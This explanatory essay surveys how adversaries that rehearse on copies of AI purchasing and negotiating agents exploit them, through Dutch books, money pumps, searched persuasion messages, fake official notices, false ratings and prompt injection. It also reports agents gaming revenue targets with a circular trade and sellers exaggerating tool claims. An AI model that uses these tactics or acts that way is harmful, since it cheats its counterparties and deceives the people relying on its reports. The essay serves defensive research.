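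Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use fixed odds and look for the best combination of bets on a whole set of events. If the agent gives event i probability pᵢ and the trader stakes bᵢ on it (a negative stake is a bet against), the sure profit is

max over b of [min over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The trader chooses the stakes that give the largest profit in the worst outcome. That profit also measures how inconsistent the forecasts are, because it equals the smallest x such that changing each probability by at most x would make them consistent.

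In one of their cases, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a stock's next daily return would fall between −1 and 0 standard deviations, and a 38.33% chance that it would fall between 0 and 1. These add up to 78.33%, but the model gave 81.67% for the whole range from −1 to 1. At these odds, a trader could buy one ticket on each part for a total of $78.33 and sell a ticket on the whole range for $81.67, where each ticket pays $100 if the return falls in its range. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the trader receives $100 and pays out $100. Otherwise, no ticket pays. The trader keeps $3.34 either way, or about 1.1 cents per dollar of the tickets' face value.

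Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, on 14 related questions about each stock. The average sure profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar of tickets for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. These models ran with their providers' default reasoning settings, so reasoning doesn't eliminate the problem.

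The inconsistencies were also repeatable. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five passes 95% of the time, so a trader could learn its odds from a copy and expect to see the same odds again. At the price given earlier, asking 14 questions cost about 5 cents. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as a phone battery being at 70%, made the model less consistent and in some cases increased the sure profit about tenfold.

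A Dutch book doesn't need repeated rounds of trading, as a money pump does, but the agent has to accept every bet in the set. An agent loses nothing this way if it only gives forecasts, and if it takes bets, it can protect itself by adding a margin, as bookmakers do. In the stock example, a margin of 1.2 cents per dollar on each ticket would remove the sure profit, but Mistral Small 3.2 would need about 20 cents on average. The owner could also have the agent set all the related odds together. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in one prompt, the sure profit fell almost to zero.

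### No known case against a deployed agent

The research literature seems to contain no case of anyone using a money pump or a Dutch book to take money from a deployed AI agent. Andrews cites a 2025 paper by Chadwick and colleagues that constructed both from language models' inconsistent answers. The bets in Andrews and Sarkar's study were hypothetical, since nobody could trade at the models' odds.

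Money pumps seem rare among humans as well. The forum post *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* suggests that the conditions for one may be too specific for an exploiter to find, or that the gain per trade may be too small to bother with. Testing copies of an AI agent could let an exploiter find those conditions, but it would not increase the gain per trade.

The nearest case with AI agents comes from *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market. Two GPT-6 Astra agents, each running a roasting company with a revenue target, each sold the other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. The trade was circular, but neither agent money-pumped the other, because the payments cancelled out and each company recorded $30,000 in revenue. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the second company with the same target, it refused the trade.

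## Searching for messages that talk an agent into bad deals

Nobody seems to have run a money pump on a deployed AI agent, but people have talked one into giving away real goods. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne et al., 2026) describes how Wall Street Journal reporters told an AI running a vending machine that they needed a PlayStation for marketing and free snacks for a company event, and showed it fabricated documents. The AI gave away snacks and accepted deals at a loss. The reporters had to think up their stories and try them on the real agent, whereas a search using copies of the agent could have tested thousands of stories before approaching the real one.

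A search over messages has far more options than a search over trades or game moves. A trader with fifty cards has 1,225 pairs to ask about, and a Go player has at most 361 places to put a stone. A seller who writes 20-word messages with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words can produce 10⁶⁰ different messages. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible ones than any seller could test.

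An adversary can also use messages to lie about the agent's situation. In Go, the server enforces the rules, so an adversary has to win with legal moves. But a negotiating agent learns much about its situation from the other side's text, such as what the product does, what it costs elsewhere, when the offer ends, who is writing and how payment works, and any of these claims could be false.

A search can vary even the tone of messages. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had AI buyers haggle over 20 items from classified ads while expressing one of seven emotions at each turn. Ten turns allow 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, sequences of emotions. An evolutionary search kept the patterns that saved the buyer most, combined them and altered them at random. Buyers that followed the evolved patterns saved more than buyers with no assigned emotion or with the same emotion throughout.

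### An opponent that learns only from profit

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, measured how much a search over messages can win in four simple bargaining games. The target agent stayed fixed. Its opponent was GPT-5.2, and the search rewrote the opponent's instructions:

1. Write three variants of each set of instructions in the current pool.
2. Play several games with each variant against the target.
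3. Keep the four variants with the highest average profit.
4. Repeat, for five rounds in all.

The search therefore tried at most about 60 sets of instructions per target. Nobody told the opponent to deceive or rated its messages. The researchers then ran 20 new games with the winning instructions and 20 with the original ones, so luck during the search couldn't inflate the result. The opponent had practised on exactly the agent it later faced, so the results show what an adversary can do with a perfect copy.

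In the ultimatum game, two players have up to ten turns to agree on a split of 100 points. Each has a cost of 30, and a player's surplus is its share minus that cost. If they agree, their surpluses add up to

100 − 30 − 30 = 40.

If the players don't agree, both get zero. If the opponent's surplus from a deal is above 40, the target's is negative, so the target would have done better to refuse. An even split gives each player 20, which is about what the opponent got before the search.

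| Target | Opponent's surplus before search | Opponent's surplus after search | Target's surplus after search | Target's surplus with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
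| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

Against GPT-OSS-120B, the opponent's surplus rose from 20.5 to 65.0, which means the target accepted five points out of 100. Tougher bargaining alone could explain a rise only to 40, because beyond that point the target loses from the deal. The target knew its own cost and could have walked away with zero, so it must have misjudged what it was agreeing to when it gave up the other 25 points.

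Some of GPT-5.2's games probably ended without a deal. GPT-5.2 lost 13.10 on average, while its opponent's surplus averaged 39.10. These averages would add up to 40 if every game had ended in a deal, but they add up to 26. That is 65% of 40, which fits deals in 13 of the 20 games. In those 13 games, the opponent would have averaged about 60 and GPT-5.2 about −20. The 95% confidence interval around the opponent's average runs from 25 to 53, which is about as wide as a mix of zeros and values near 60 would produce. So GPT-5.2 seems to have avoided a deal about a third of the time, and otherwise to have accepted terms nearly as bad as those that GPT-OSS-120B accepted.

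The search raised the opponent's profit against all six targets in the other three games too. In one game, the opponent buys something worth 80 to it from a seller whose cost is 40. After the search, GPT-OSS-120B sold at about 20 on average, half its cost, while GPT-5.2 sold at about 43, a small profit. In another, two players each value a project at 70 and must together commit 100 to fund it. GPT-OSS-120B covered the whole 100 every time, and the opponent paid nothing. In the auction, both bidders valued the item at 30, and the opponent's average profit against GPT-OSS-120B rose from 12.2 to 29.15, which means the opponent nearly always won and paid almost nothing.

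Wang, Politi and colleagues sorted the opponent's messages into 21 groups. Some are ordinary bargaining, such as a low opening offer, a deadline or a question about the other side's lowest price. About half involve a fake notice from whoever runs the game, with invented rules or penalties for haggling. Others misstate how the payoffs work, so that a terrible split looks generous. The researchers write that the opponent didn't mainly rely on prompt injection, but several of the groups have that label. A false belief about the rules can have the same effect as a false instruction.

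The researchers also tested a defence that takes little effort. They picked out each target's worst games, had the model summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, and added the rules to its instructions. Against the same opponent, all six targets then made a profit in the ultimatum game, although less than half of what an even split would have given them. Such rules may help an agent recognise certain tricks without making its preferences more coherent.

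But an adversary with a copy of the improved agent can search again. Wang, Politi and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that the rules still worked against new searches in most but not all settings. KataGo's developers had less success, since their repairs largely stopped the original attack but not retrained attacks.

### Training the negotiator itself

An adversary with more computing power can train its own agent's weights instead of rewriting that agent's instructions. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to sell everyday goods such as rice and soap to a frozen copy of the original model. A training run took up to a day on eight graphics chips. The seller's reward was its share of the gap between the two sides' reservation prices. The seller knew both prices, while the buyer knew only a range for the seller's price.

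Knowing the buyer's limit helped sellers surprisingly little without training. Five models tested in the same situation, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, kept only 28% to 42% of the gain as informed sellers, because they tended to concede towards the buyer's low offers. Training Qwen with one of the two methods raised its average price by 47% of the available gain, to above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average.

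An AI judge rated the trained sellers up to 0.72 points less honest on a scale from 0 to 4, but the damage came mainly through their offers. In an example from a related run, in which one model trained in both roles, the trained and untrained versions wrote nearly the same bland pleasantries, but only the trained version made offers past the other side's limit. A filter for deceptive wording would miss such offers, but a simple check outside the model would stop them by blocking any bid above the buyer's limit.

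When one model trained by negotiating against itself as buyer and seller, prices ended up favouring the seller, and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. In some conditions, the two sides' combined gain fell by up to 14% of what was available.

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an AI buyer against an AI seller. They blocked any sale below the seller's cost, so the buyer could take the seller's profit but could not make it sell at a loss. At first, the buyer opened with offers close to its full budget. It then learned to open very low, which caused many talks to break down. Finally, it learned to support its low offers with persuasion and to concede when it had to.

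The trained buyer, a 30-billion-parameter model, took a larger share of the gain than models more than ten times its size. It also did well against stronger sellers it hadn't practised with, whereas the adversary trained against KataGo rarely beat other Go programs. Presumably, learning to bargain well transfers better than learning to exploit a weakness in one program. A price floor limits what a seller can lose on each sale, but a trained buyer can still take most of the profit above it.

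### Thirty thousand odd stories

A search can only find tactics that someone or something proposes. When Huang and colleagues asked language models for negotiating tactics, the models suggested familiar ones, such as low opening offers and appeals to authority, which the target models handled well. The Microsoft team therefore had a model turn each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles into about a dozen tactics, roughly 30,000 in all. In one, based on an article about neural networks, the buyer claims that its payment software has reached a mathematical limit and can't go above $3.

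The new tactics made the conversations much more varied. A score measuring how many phrases the conversations shared fell from 0.85 without the tactics to 0.47 with them.

The buyers used these tactics to haggle over ten coffee beans, which the seller valued at $4 each and the buyer at $8. The seller made a loss, by accepting less than $4 a bean, in 0.5% of negotiations when it was GPT-5, 0.2% when it was Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1% when it was Qwen3-4B, a small open model. No seller made a loss in 1,000 rounds between two GPT-5 agents without the tactics.

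Without the tactics, GPT-5 could easily have had no losses in 1,000 rounds even if its true loss rate were about 0.3%, so the tactics may have raised that rate by as little as 0.2 percentage points. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the other two sellers lost money without the tactics, and a model as small as Qwen3-4B might sometimes sell at a loss anyway.

These rates are also averages over thousands of tactics, and the researchers don't report how often the best one works when a buyer repeats it. The averages therefore can't show whether a few tactics work reliably enough to make a search worthwhile. This would be fairly easy to test. Trying every tactic once on GPT-5 would produce about 150 successes, and repeating each successful tactic 20 times would take only 3,000 more negotiations.

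Huang and colleagues suspect that the odd stories work because safety training and testing concentrate on tricks that fool people, so models have learned to answer those tricks but not stories too absurd to fool a human seller. This explanation only partly fits the results of the profit-driven search. Some of the messages the search selected were strange, but others used fake official notices and invented deadlines, which are old tricks for fooling people. A familiar trick may work again once a search has adjusted its wording to a particular target.

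### Listings written for AI buyers

Many sellers never negotiate and just write a listing, which the shopping agent reads alongside others. In the shopping experiment by Allouah and colleagues, an AI rewrote a seller's product description once, with instructions not to invent features. The rewrite still raised the product's market share by an average of 2.69 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.83 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.64 points with GPT-4.1.

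About 90% of the total gain came from six of the 24 combinations of product and buyer, where market share rose by 9 to 23.6 points. The experiment can't show whether further rewrites would have helped the other sellers.

Competition between sellers can also act as a search. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, AI sellers of data tools could rewrite their tools' descriptions 19 times. The worst results came from sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, which copied the claims of the most popular tools until about half of the data fields listed in a description were missing from the seller's own sample output.

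The buyers could then no longer tell the tools apart, and chose the first one listed 61% to 79% of the time. The best Amazon tool's share of choices fell from 63% to 11%. The success rate of buyers looking for Instagram data fell from 77% to 40%.

Writing for AI buyers isn't harmful in itself. Under the other four models, sellers mostly added fields that their tools did return, and in most of those markets buyers became slightly more successful than before. Adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tools return made the Gemini sellers exaggerate only mildly. A vendor who profits from exaggeration has little reason to add that sentence, so Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms accompany each tool's description with their own records of what the tool returned.

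False numbers can fool agents even when no one has searched for a message that works. In November 2026, Slobodan Manić of the publication No Hacks sent nine models shopping for Christmas presents and described the results in Search Engine Journal. On 3,240 trips, one of the ten listings was a fake deal, with a perfect 5.0 rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price a fifth to a quarter of the others. The models bought it 37% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 never did in 360 trips, while Gemini 4 Argon bought it 16% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and Claude Haiku 5.5 60%.

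The rating probably explains much of the fake's success. When Manić removed the fake, the listing with 4.9 stars got 78% of purchases, and the one with a real lower price got only 16%. Allouah and colleagues had found that older models were similarly sensitive to ratings. An extra tenth of a star raised a product's chance of being selected from 10% to between 15% and 20%. The models also bought the fake more often when the user asked for the best value (53% of trips) than when the user stated no preference (19%).

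Another listing, which carried a hidden note telling AIs to choose it, won only 14 of the 6,156 trips. So these models almost never followed the hidden command but often acted on a false rating. A filter for hidden instructions wouldn't catch a false rating, which looks like any other fact in a listing.

The models wrote that a deal looked suspicious 315 times, and bought the fake anyway in 137 of those cases. Claude Sonnet wrote before one purchase that the price "could be a trap, but nothing in the data points to that". Buying a doubtful product is sometimes the right choice. If a candle is worth $40 to the user and costs $24 elsewhere, a $6 listing is the better buy as long as the chance that it is genuine exceeds 55%. But the models could have asked the user about a suspicious price first, and none did.

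Manić invented the shops, and no money changed hands. He also tested the models directly, whereas the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps may add their own checks. But he used the same kind of fake throughout and didn't try to improve it. The test cost $69.97, or just over a cent a trip. At that price, a fraudster could test 500 combinations of price, rating and review count 50 times each for less than $300. Opus 5.5 resisted one fake 360 times, which is weak evidence that it would resist the best of 500.

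### What an equally capable defender can see

AI safety researchers have debated whether a defender could keep up with this kind of search. The optimistic argument is that predicting a message's effect takes about as much skill whether the goal is to block the message or to send it. If a seller finds that a pitch raises the chance of a sale from 50% to 65%, the buyer's operator can find the same effect by running its own copies with and without the pitch, and then have the agent discount the pitch. If the defender knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't push the defender's final judgement in a predictable direction, because the defender would predict the push too and correct for it.

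However, the agent's operator doesn't see the rejected drafts. When a seller sends the best of a thousand pitches, the operator sees only one persuasive pitch, which might be persuasive because the product is good.

Suppose that pitches for an ordinary pair of headphones succeed 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Only about 1 in 740 first drafts would reach 65%, but a seller who generates a thousand drafts has a 74% chance of getting at least one that does. An operator who saw such a pitch and knew that the headphones were ordinary could be almost certain that the seller had searched. But if the headphones are better than their rivals, a first draft might easily reach 65%, and the agent should buy them.

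The operator can sometimes replace the missing drafts with its own. If it knows the facts about the headphones, it can have a model write a hundred plain descriptions and measure how often they succeed. If they succeed 50% of the time and the seller's pitch succeeds 65% of the time, the extra 15 percentage points come from the wording. This works only if the seller knows nothing important that the operator doesn't. If the seller claims forty hours of battery life and only the seller knows the real figure, predicting the claim's effect won't reveal whether it is true, so the operator has to check it another way, such as with an independent test.

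Repeated dealings also help the defender. One message could be unusually persuasive by chance, but if a seller's messages keep leading the agent into bad purchases, the operator can learn to distrust them. A fraudster who deals with each victim only once avoids this, unless the victims' operators share their records.

Being as capable as its opponent does not protect an agent if only the opponent searches for persuasive messages. In the ultimatum game, GPT-5.2 lost to an opponent that also ran on GPT-5.2, because the opponent had practiced beforehand and the target had no copies it could use to check the messages it received.

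Checking also costs money. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65%, an operator needs to test about 170 copies with the pitch and 170 without it, which costs $1.19 at the earlier price of $0.0035 a query. The seller pays for its search once and can use the pitch on 10,000 agents. If each agent had a separate operator, their checks would cost $11,900 in total, compared with $3,504 for the seller's more thorough search.

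A company that runs all 10,000 agents could check the pitch once and reuse the result. The seller could respond by switching between several pitches, but it would have to pay for a longer search, since only one or two drafts in a thousand reach 65%.

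## Which kind of loss grows most

Copies make exploits easier to find in every channel, but an exploit that is easy to find may steal very little money. The increase in an agent's losses also depends on how much better the best input works than the average one, how well that input transfers to the real agent, how much money each use takes, and how many deployed agents it works on.

The table below compares the channels on these five points. It splits game-theoretic losses into two columns because beating an agent in a closed game, with fixed rules and no messages, has little in common with learning its price limit.

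| | Closed games | Price limits | Money pumps | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, live and on copies | 115 years of live play; a million games on copies | Live, only a refusal leaves the sale open; seven questions to copies | Hundreds of odd live offers; about $4 to ask copies about every pair of 50 cards | Live failures can raise an alarm; under $2 to test 500 drafts on copies |
| Best input against average | 97% of games instead of almost none | $50 of revenue per buyer instead of $25 | A fee on every swap instead of nothing | In one bargaining game, a surplus of up to 65 instead of about 20 |
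| Transfer | High to the same version, low to other programs | Complete if copies share the limit, weak if it is private | High if answers are stable and the agent forgets its trades | Varies with instructions and filters |
| Taken per use | The stake | Up to the buyer's whole gain | A small fee | Up to the whole price |
| Reach | Agents running the same program | Agents with a shared or readable limit | Agents that swap goods or take bets | Agents that read strangers' text |

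Prompt injection has the most evidence on transfer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models with hidden instructions, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. An adversary who doesn't know which model it will face should therefore practise on the most robust one it can rent.

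One template, with minor changes, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. By comparison, the adversary trained against KataGo rarely beat other Go programs.

How well attacks transfer also depends on the agent's instructions. *CounterSteer* (2026) tested attacks that people had developed against other models. They worked 7% of the time when the agent's prompt warned it about injected commands, and 25% when it didn't. A seller who tested these attacks on a copy without the warnings would have expected more than three times as many successes as it got against an agent that had them.

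The effect of a sales phrase also varies between models. Buecheler and colleagues found that "Recommended by audio experts" let a seller charge 19.8% more when the buyer was GPT-4o, but only 1.6% more when it was Claude Sonnet.

### One purchasing agent, four losses

Suppose an office's purchasing agent haggles over 100 purchases of about $200 each year, bids in 50 sealed auctions for used equipment, and deals with one trader who offers exchanges. The invented figures below compare a year in which nobody has rehearsed on copies of the agent with a year in which everybody has.

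- In the auctions, a rival who doesn't know the agent's bidding habits costs it $2 each time, and a rival who knows them costs it $10.
- Sellers who haven't rehearsed get $5 more per purchase than they would have settled for. Sellers who have learned to read the agent's limit get $20 more.
- The trader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting on a preference cycle without copies and a 50% chance with them. A cycle brings in nine fees of $1 before the agent stops trading.
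- A seller's false claim makes the agent spend $200 on something worthless in 1% of purchases if the seller sends a first draft, and in 15% if the seller sends the best of many drafts.

| | Loss without rehearsal | Loss with rehearsal | Ratio | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auctions | $100 | $500 | 5 | $400 |
| Price limit | $500 | $2,000 | 4 | $1,500 |
| Money pump | About 1 cent | $4.50 | 500 | $4.49 |
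| Manipulation | $200 | $3,000 | 15 | $2,800 |

Losses to the money pump grow the most by ratio and the least by amount. The ratio also depends heavily on the trader's live chance, which nobody can measure well. If that chance were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the ratio would be 5,000, but the increase would change by less than a cent.

Real data on repeated attacks show the same pattern. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that going from one try to 15 raised the success rate of prompt injection from 0.2% to 2.0% on Claude Opus 5, and from 3.1% to 20.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate grew by a larger factor on Opus 5 (10 against 6.5), but by many more percentage points on GPT-5.6 Sol (16.9 against 1.8).

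An owner deciding what to protect should look at the amount. The ratio helps the owner judge how reassuring a clean record is. An agent that has never lost money to a cycle in live trading could still lose money to the first trader who tests a copy of it.

### The case for putting manipulation first

For agents built on language models, losses from manipulation probably grow most in absolute terms. Manipulation gives an attacker the most options to search through, and one successful message can cost the agent the full value of a deal or more.

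One objection is that some 2026 models resist prompt injection far better than their predecessors. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of tries on Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.70% on Opus 5. With safeguards that check both the incoming text and the agent's actions, all 1,290 tries on Opus 5 failed. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to hijack an AI assistant failed, though he warns that a more sophisticated approach could still succeed.

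Progress is uneven, however. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, another 2026 model, failed on 29.7% of the browser attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed into the chat but on 3.77% of those hidden in outside content, which a purchasing agent reads all day.

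These tests also measure only whether a model obeys a hidden command. A purchasing agent can lose just as much by believing a false rating. In the Christmas shopping test, Gemini 4 Argon bought the fake deal on 16% of trips and GPT-6.1 Sol on 22%. In the invented example, manipulation adds more to the loss than price limits do if rehearsed claims work in more than 8.5% of purchases. Claude Opus 5.5 never bought the fake deal, so price limits might add more for an agent running on it, unless a search found a better fake.

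A more serious objection is that most sellers won't lie. Any seller can legally try to read a buyer's limit, but selling worthless goods with false claims is fraud. If all the sellers in the example read limits and only one in ten lied, rehearsal would add $1,500 in losses through price limits and $280 through manipulation. Manipulation would add more only if over half the sellers lied.

Honest sellers can still choose their words. In the test by Buecheler and colleagues, the best of nine sales sentences was worth 13.3 percentage points more than the average, or about $27 on a $200 purchase. They also found no sign that different kinds of sentences weakened each other when combined, although six product pairs were too few to rule out a moderate effect. Some of that $27 may reflect real evidence of quality, so it may not all be a loss to the buyer.

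The channels are also hard to compare because the studies behind them use different tasks, models and units. No study seems to have tested one agent on every channel. The bargaining experiments by Wang, Politi and colleagues come closest, because the opponent could gain through both its messages and its moves. Against GPT-5.2, the search roughly doubled the opponent's average profit in all four games, for example from 7.6 to 16.8 in the auction and from 17.9 to 36.8 in the trading game. Many of the winning messages were fake official notices, which suggests that misleading the target was often the easiest way to profit.

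However, that result may be partly due to the method. The search rewrote the opponent's instructions, which works better for finding new messages than for finding new bidding strategies. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a seller's weights instead, most of the damage came from its offers.

### The other three placings

In a closed game, an adversary can't send messages and has to win with legal moves, so it can only take something by exploiting the agent's policy. The gain from rehearsal can be close to the maximum, as it was against KataGo. But rehearsal reveals nothing useful in games small enough for the agent to compute a minimax policy. Closed games also matter little for most purchasing agents, which seldom play anything as closed as Go.

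For the purchasing agent, losses tied to its price limit grow second most, but only if sellers can infer that limit. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products, with budgets ranging from 20% below the estimated wholesale price to 20% above the retail price. Buyers with large budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts, although they were instructed to get the lowest possible price. The budget therefore affects behaviour that a seller can observe, and a seller who had practised on copies of the agent could learn to infer a large budget from an early concession.

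The same result also supports ranking this loss lower. If agents with large budgets already overpay sellers who know nothing about them, rehearsal can add less to the overpayment. A rival shop's price also limits what a seller can charge, and a confidential number is much harder to discover than a description of the shopper.

Training a buying agent to recognise lies wouldn't protect its spending limit, because the seller doesn't need to lie. Agents can also exceed their limits, as some of the buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment did when they spent more than their budgets.

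Money pumps come last because each swap yields only a small fee and the agent has to keep trading. The main exception is agents that take bets, since the profit from a Dutch book grows with the stakes. At the 1.1 cents per dollar in the earlier stock example, a trader who could place $1 million of tickets at the agent's odds would make a guaranteed $11,000. An agent that let strangers bet that much without adding a margin would stand to lose more than the office's purchasing agent, but no such agent is known.

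### A more accurate buyer that did worse

*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) shows why choosing the agent that makes the fewest mistakes can fail when sellers respond to the mistakes that remain, so ranking the channels may still be necessary.

Ning built an artificial market in which two sellers offered subscriptions to a buyer, the small open model Qwen3-8B, which could choose either seller or neither. Each seller chose a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 and one of three ways to describe its fees: directly, with the clauses reordered, or with quantities that the buyer had to convert. The description never changed what the buyer would pay. Each seller therefore had nine options, and Ning tested all 81 combinations in 48 scenarios with different fees, usage and service values.

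Two versions of the buyer matter most here. In the first, the buyer wrote a formula for each contract's total cost, a calculator computed the totals, and a fixed rule picked the better offer. In the second, the buyer received the contracts with their correct totals and chose between them itself.

| | Calculator | Verified totals |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the best option | 84.00% | 68.57% |
| Average loss from wrong choices | 8.22 | 13.23 |
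| Worst-case surplus once sellers respond | 32.92 | 53.06 |

The first two rows give every combination of seller choices equal weight, and the calculator does better on both. For the last row, Ning looked for correlated equilibria, which are patterns of joint choices where neither seller, once told its own part, would gain by doing something else. The row shows the buyer's average surplus in the worst equilibrium for buyers, measured in the simulation's own units.

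The calculator version went wrong in two ways. In 798 of its 7,776 decisions, the model failed to write a usable formula, so the buyer chose neither seller and missed a good offer. In another 446, the formulas were usable but misstated the contracts, and the buyer made the wrong choice. In one scenario, the first service was worth 288 to the buyer and cost 166.8, and the second was worth 348 and cost 288. The model left some charges out of its formulas, so the calculator returned costs of 129 and 162, and the buyer chose the second service, for a surplus of 60 instead of 121.2.

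Sellers could profit from such mistakes. When a seller's rival charged a markup of 4 and reordered its clauses, the seller earned more with the calculator buyer by doing the same (28.23) than by charging the markup and describing its fees directly (17.73) or by removing the markup (20.40). With the buyer that had verified totals, a seller that described its fees directly earned more without the markup (34.20) than with it (31.87). Sellers therefore had a reason to undercut each other only when the buyer had the totals.

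More reasoning didn't solve the problem either. On 12 of the scenarios, Ning let the model reason at length without a calculator or verified totals. It chose the best option more often than the calculator version did (86.93% vs. 82.41% of the time), but its worst-case surplus was lower (−4.25 vs. 18.14).

The size of the reversal is uncertain. Ning also calculated the sellers' choices from 32 scenarios and tested them on the other 16. The buyer with verified totals did better by 25.51, with a 95% interval from 10.69 to 42.08, but this treats the sellers' choices as fixed, and they were no longer an exact equilibrium in the new scenarios. When Ning resampled all 48 scenarios and recalculated the equilibria each time, the advantage ranged from −13.32 to 33.77, so a different set of contracts might have favoured the calculator.

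Other limits make the result hard to generalise. Ning tested one 8-billion-parameter model on invented contracts, with a single response to each prompt. The sellers couldn't choose a markup below zero, and they ended up at zero when facing the buyer with verified totals. That buyer got its totals free and without errors, and it differed from the calculator version in several ways at once. No real sellers took part, and Ning notes that a seller won't necessarily find a profitable mistake that exists.

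Anyone with copies of the buyer could find it easily. Ning needed 7,776 decisions to map each version's responses. At the earlier price of $0.0035 a query, these would cost about $27, or somewhat more because these buyers reason before answering.

Average accuracy doesn't show which agent will lose less to such a search, because the adversary chooses the offers the agent sees after testing. Suppose agent A picks the best offer 99% of the time and loses $100 when it doesn't, while agent B picks the best offer 80% of the time and loses $10 otherwise. On random offers, A loses an average of $1 per choice and B loses $2. But a seller who can find and repeat the offers that fool each agent takes $100 from A each time and $10 from B.

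A test against an adversary can also give a misleading ranking if the adversary hasn't searched hard enough. In Gray Swan's coding tests, the weaker version of the automated attacker succeeded less often against Claude Opus 5 than against Fable 5.1, but the stronger version succeeded far more often against Opus 5.

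## Whether the losses push agents toward coherence

When everyone rehearses, the office's purchasing agent loses $3,000 a year to false claims, $2,000 through its price limit and $4.50 to a money pump. These losses change the agent only if someone bears them, notices them, traces them to the agent's behaviour, and alters the agent's training, its instructions or the product around it.

### From a loss to a changed agent

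The office bears the loss, but usually only the model's developer can retrain the agent. The developer has a reason to act if customers complain or leave, and customers complain only about losses they notice. The office will notice a worthless $200 delivery, but it can easily miss nine $1 fees among a hundred purchases. It cannot detect a price $20 higher than necessary, because it never learns what the seller would have accepted.

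A customer who notices a loss may not blame the agent. When worthless goods arrive, it is natural to blame the seller and stop buying from them. To find a preference cycle, the office would have to test copies of the agent, as the trader did. The tests would cost only a few dollars, but someone would have to suspect a cycle before running them.

Even if the losses prompt a repair, the easiest one may leave the agent's preferences unchanged. For example, a rule against buying back recently sold goods would stop the money pump without removing the cycle in the agent's preferences.

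Small losses matter more to a developer that sells the same agent to many customers. If 10,000 offices used this agent, rehearsal would increase their combined annual losses by $28 million from manipulation, $15 million from price limits, $4 million from auctions and about $45,000 from money pumps. A $100,000 repair that worked would pay for itself within days or weeks in the first three cases, but would take more than two years to do so for money pumps.

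An agent able to change its own preferences might not treat the loss as a reason to do so. AI Impacts points out that the agent could infer that losing the money was good, since it approved of every exchange that led there. If the agent's creators make the changes, AI Impacts finds it less clear that they have any extra motive to make it coherent. They already want the agent to share their preferences, and if theirs are consistent, an agent that shares them will be consistent too.

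### The argument that capable agents will maximise expected utility

Some AI researchers have argued for a much stronger pressure toward coherence. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) traces the argument to Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The argument is that an agent that doesn't act as an expected utility maximiser will accept some series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss. Advanced AI will be very capable, and a capable agent won't accept sure losses, so advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility.

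The argument draws on a theorem about preferences. An agent's choices fit expected utility maximisation if its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.
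- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse.

The theorem involves no trades or losses, so the argument also needs, for each condition, a money pump against agents that violate it. Bales finds none for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any risk of some outcome, however small. A seller who discovered this by probing a copy could sell the agent insurance many times, a penny at a time. But the agent would get protection it values each time, so it would not face a certain loss.

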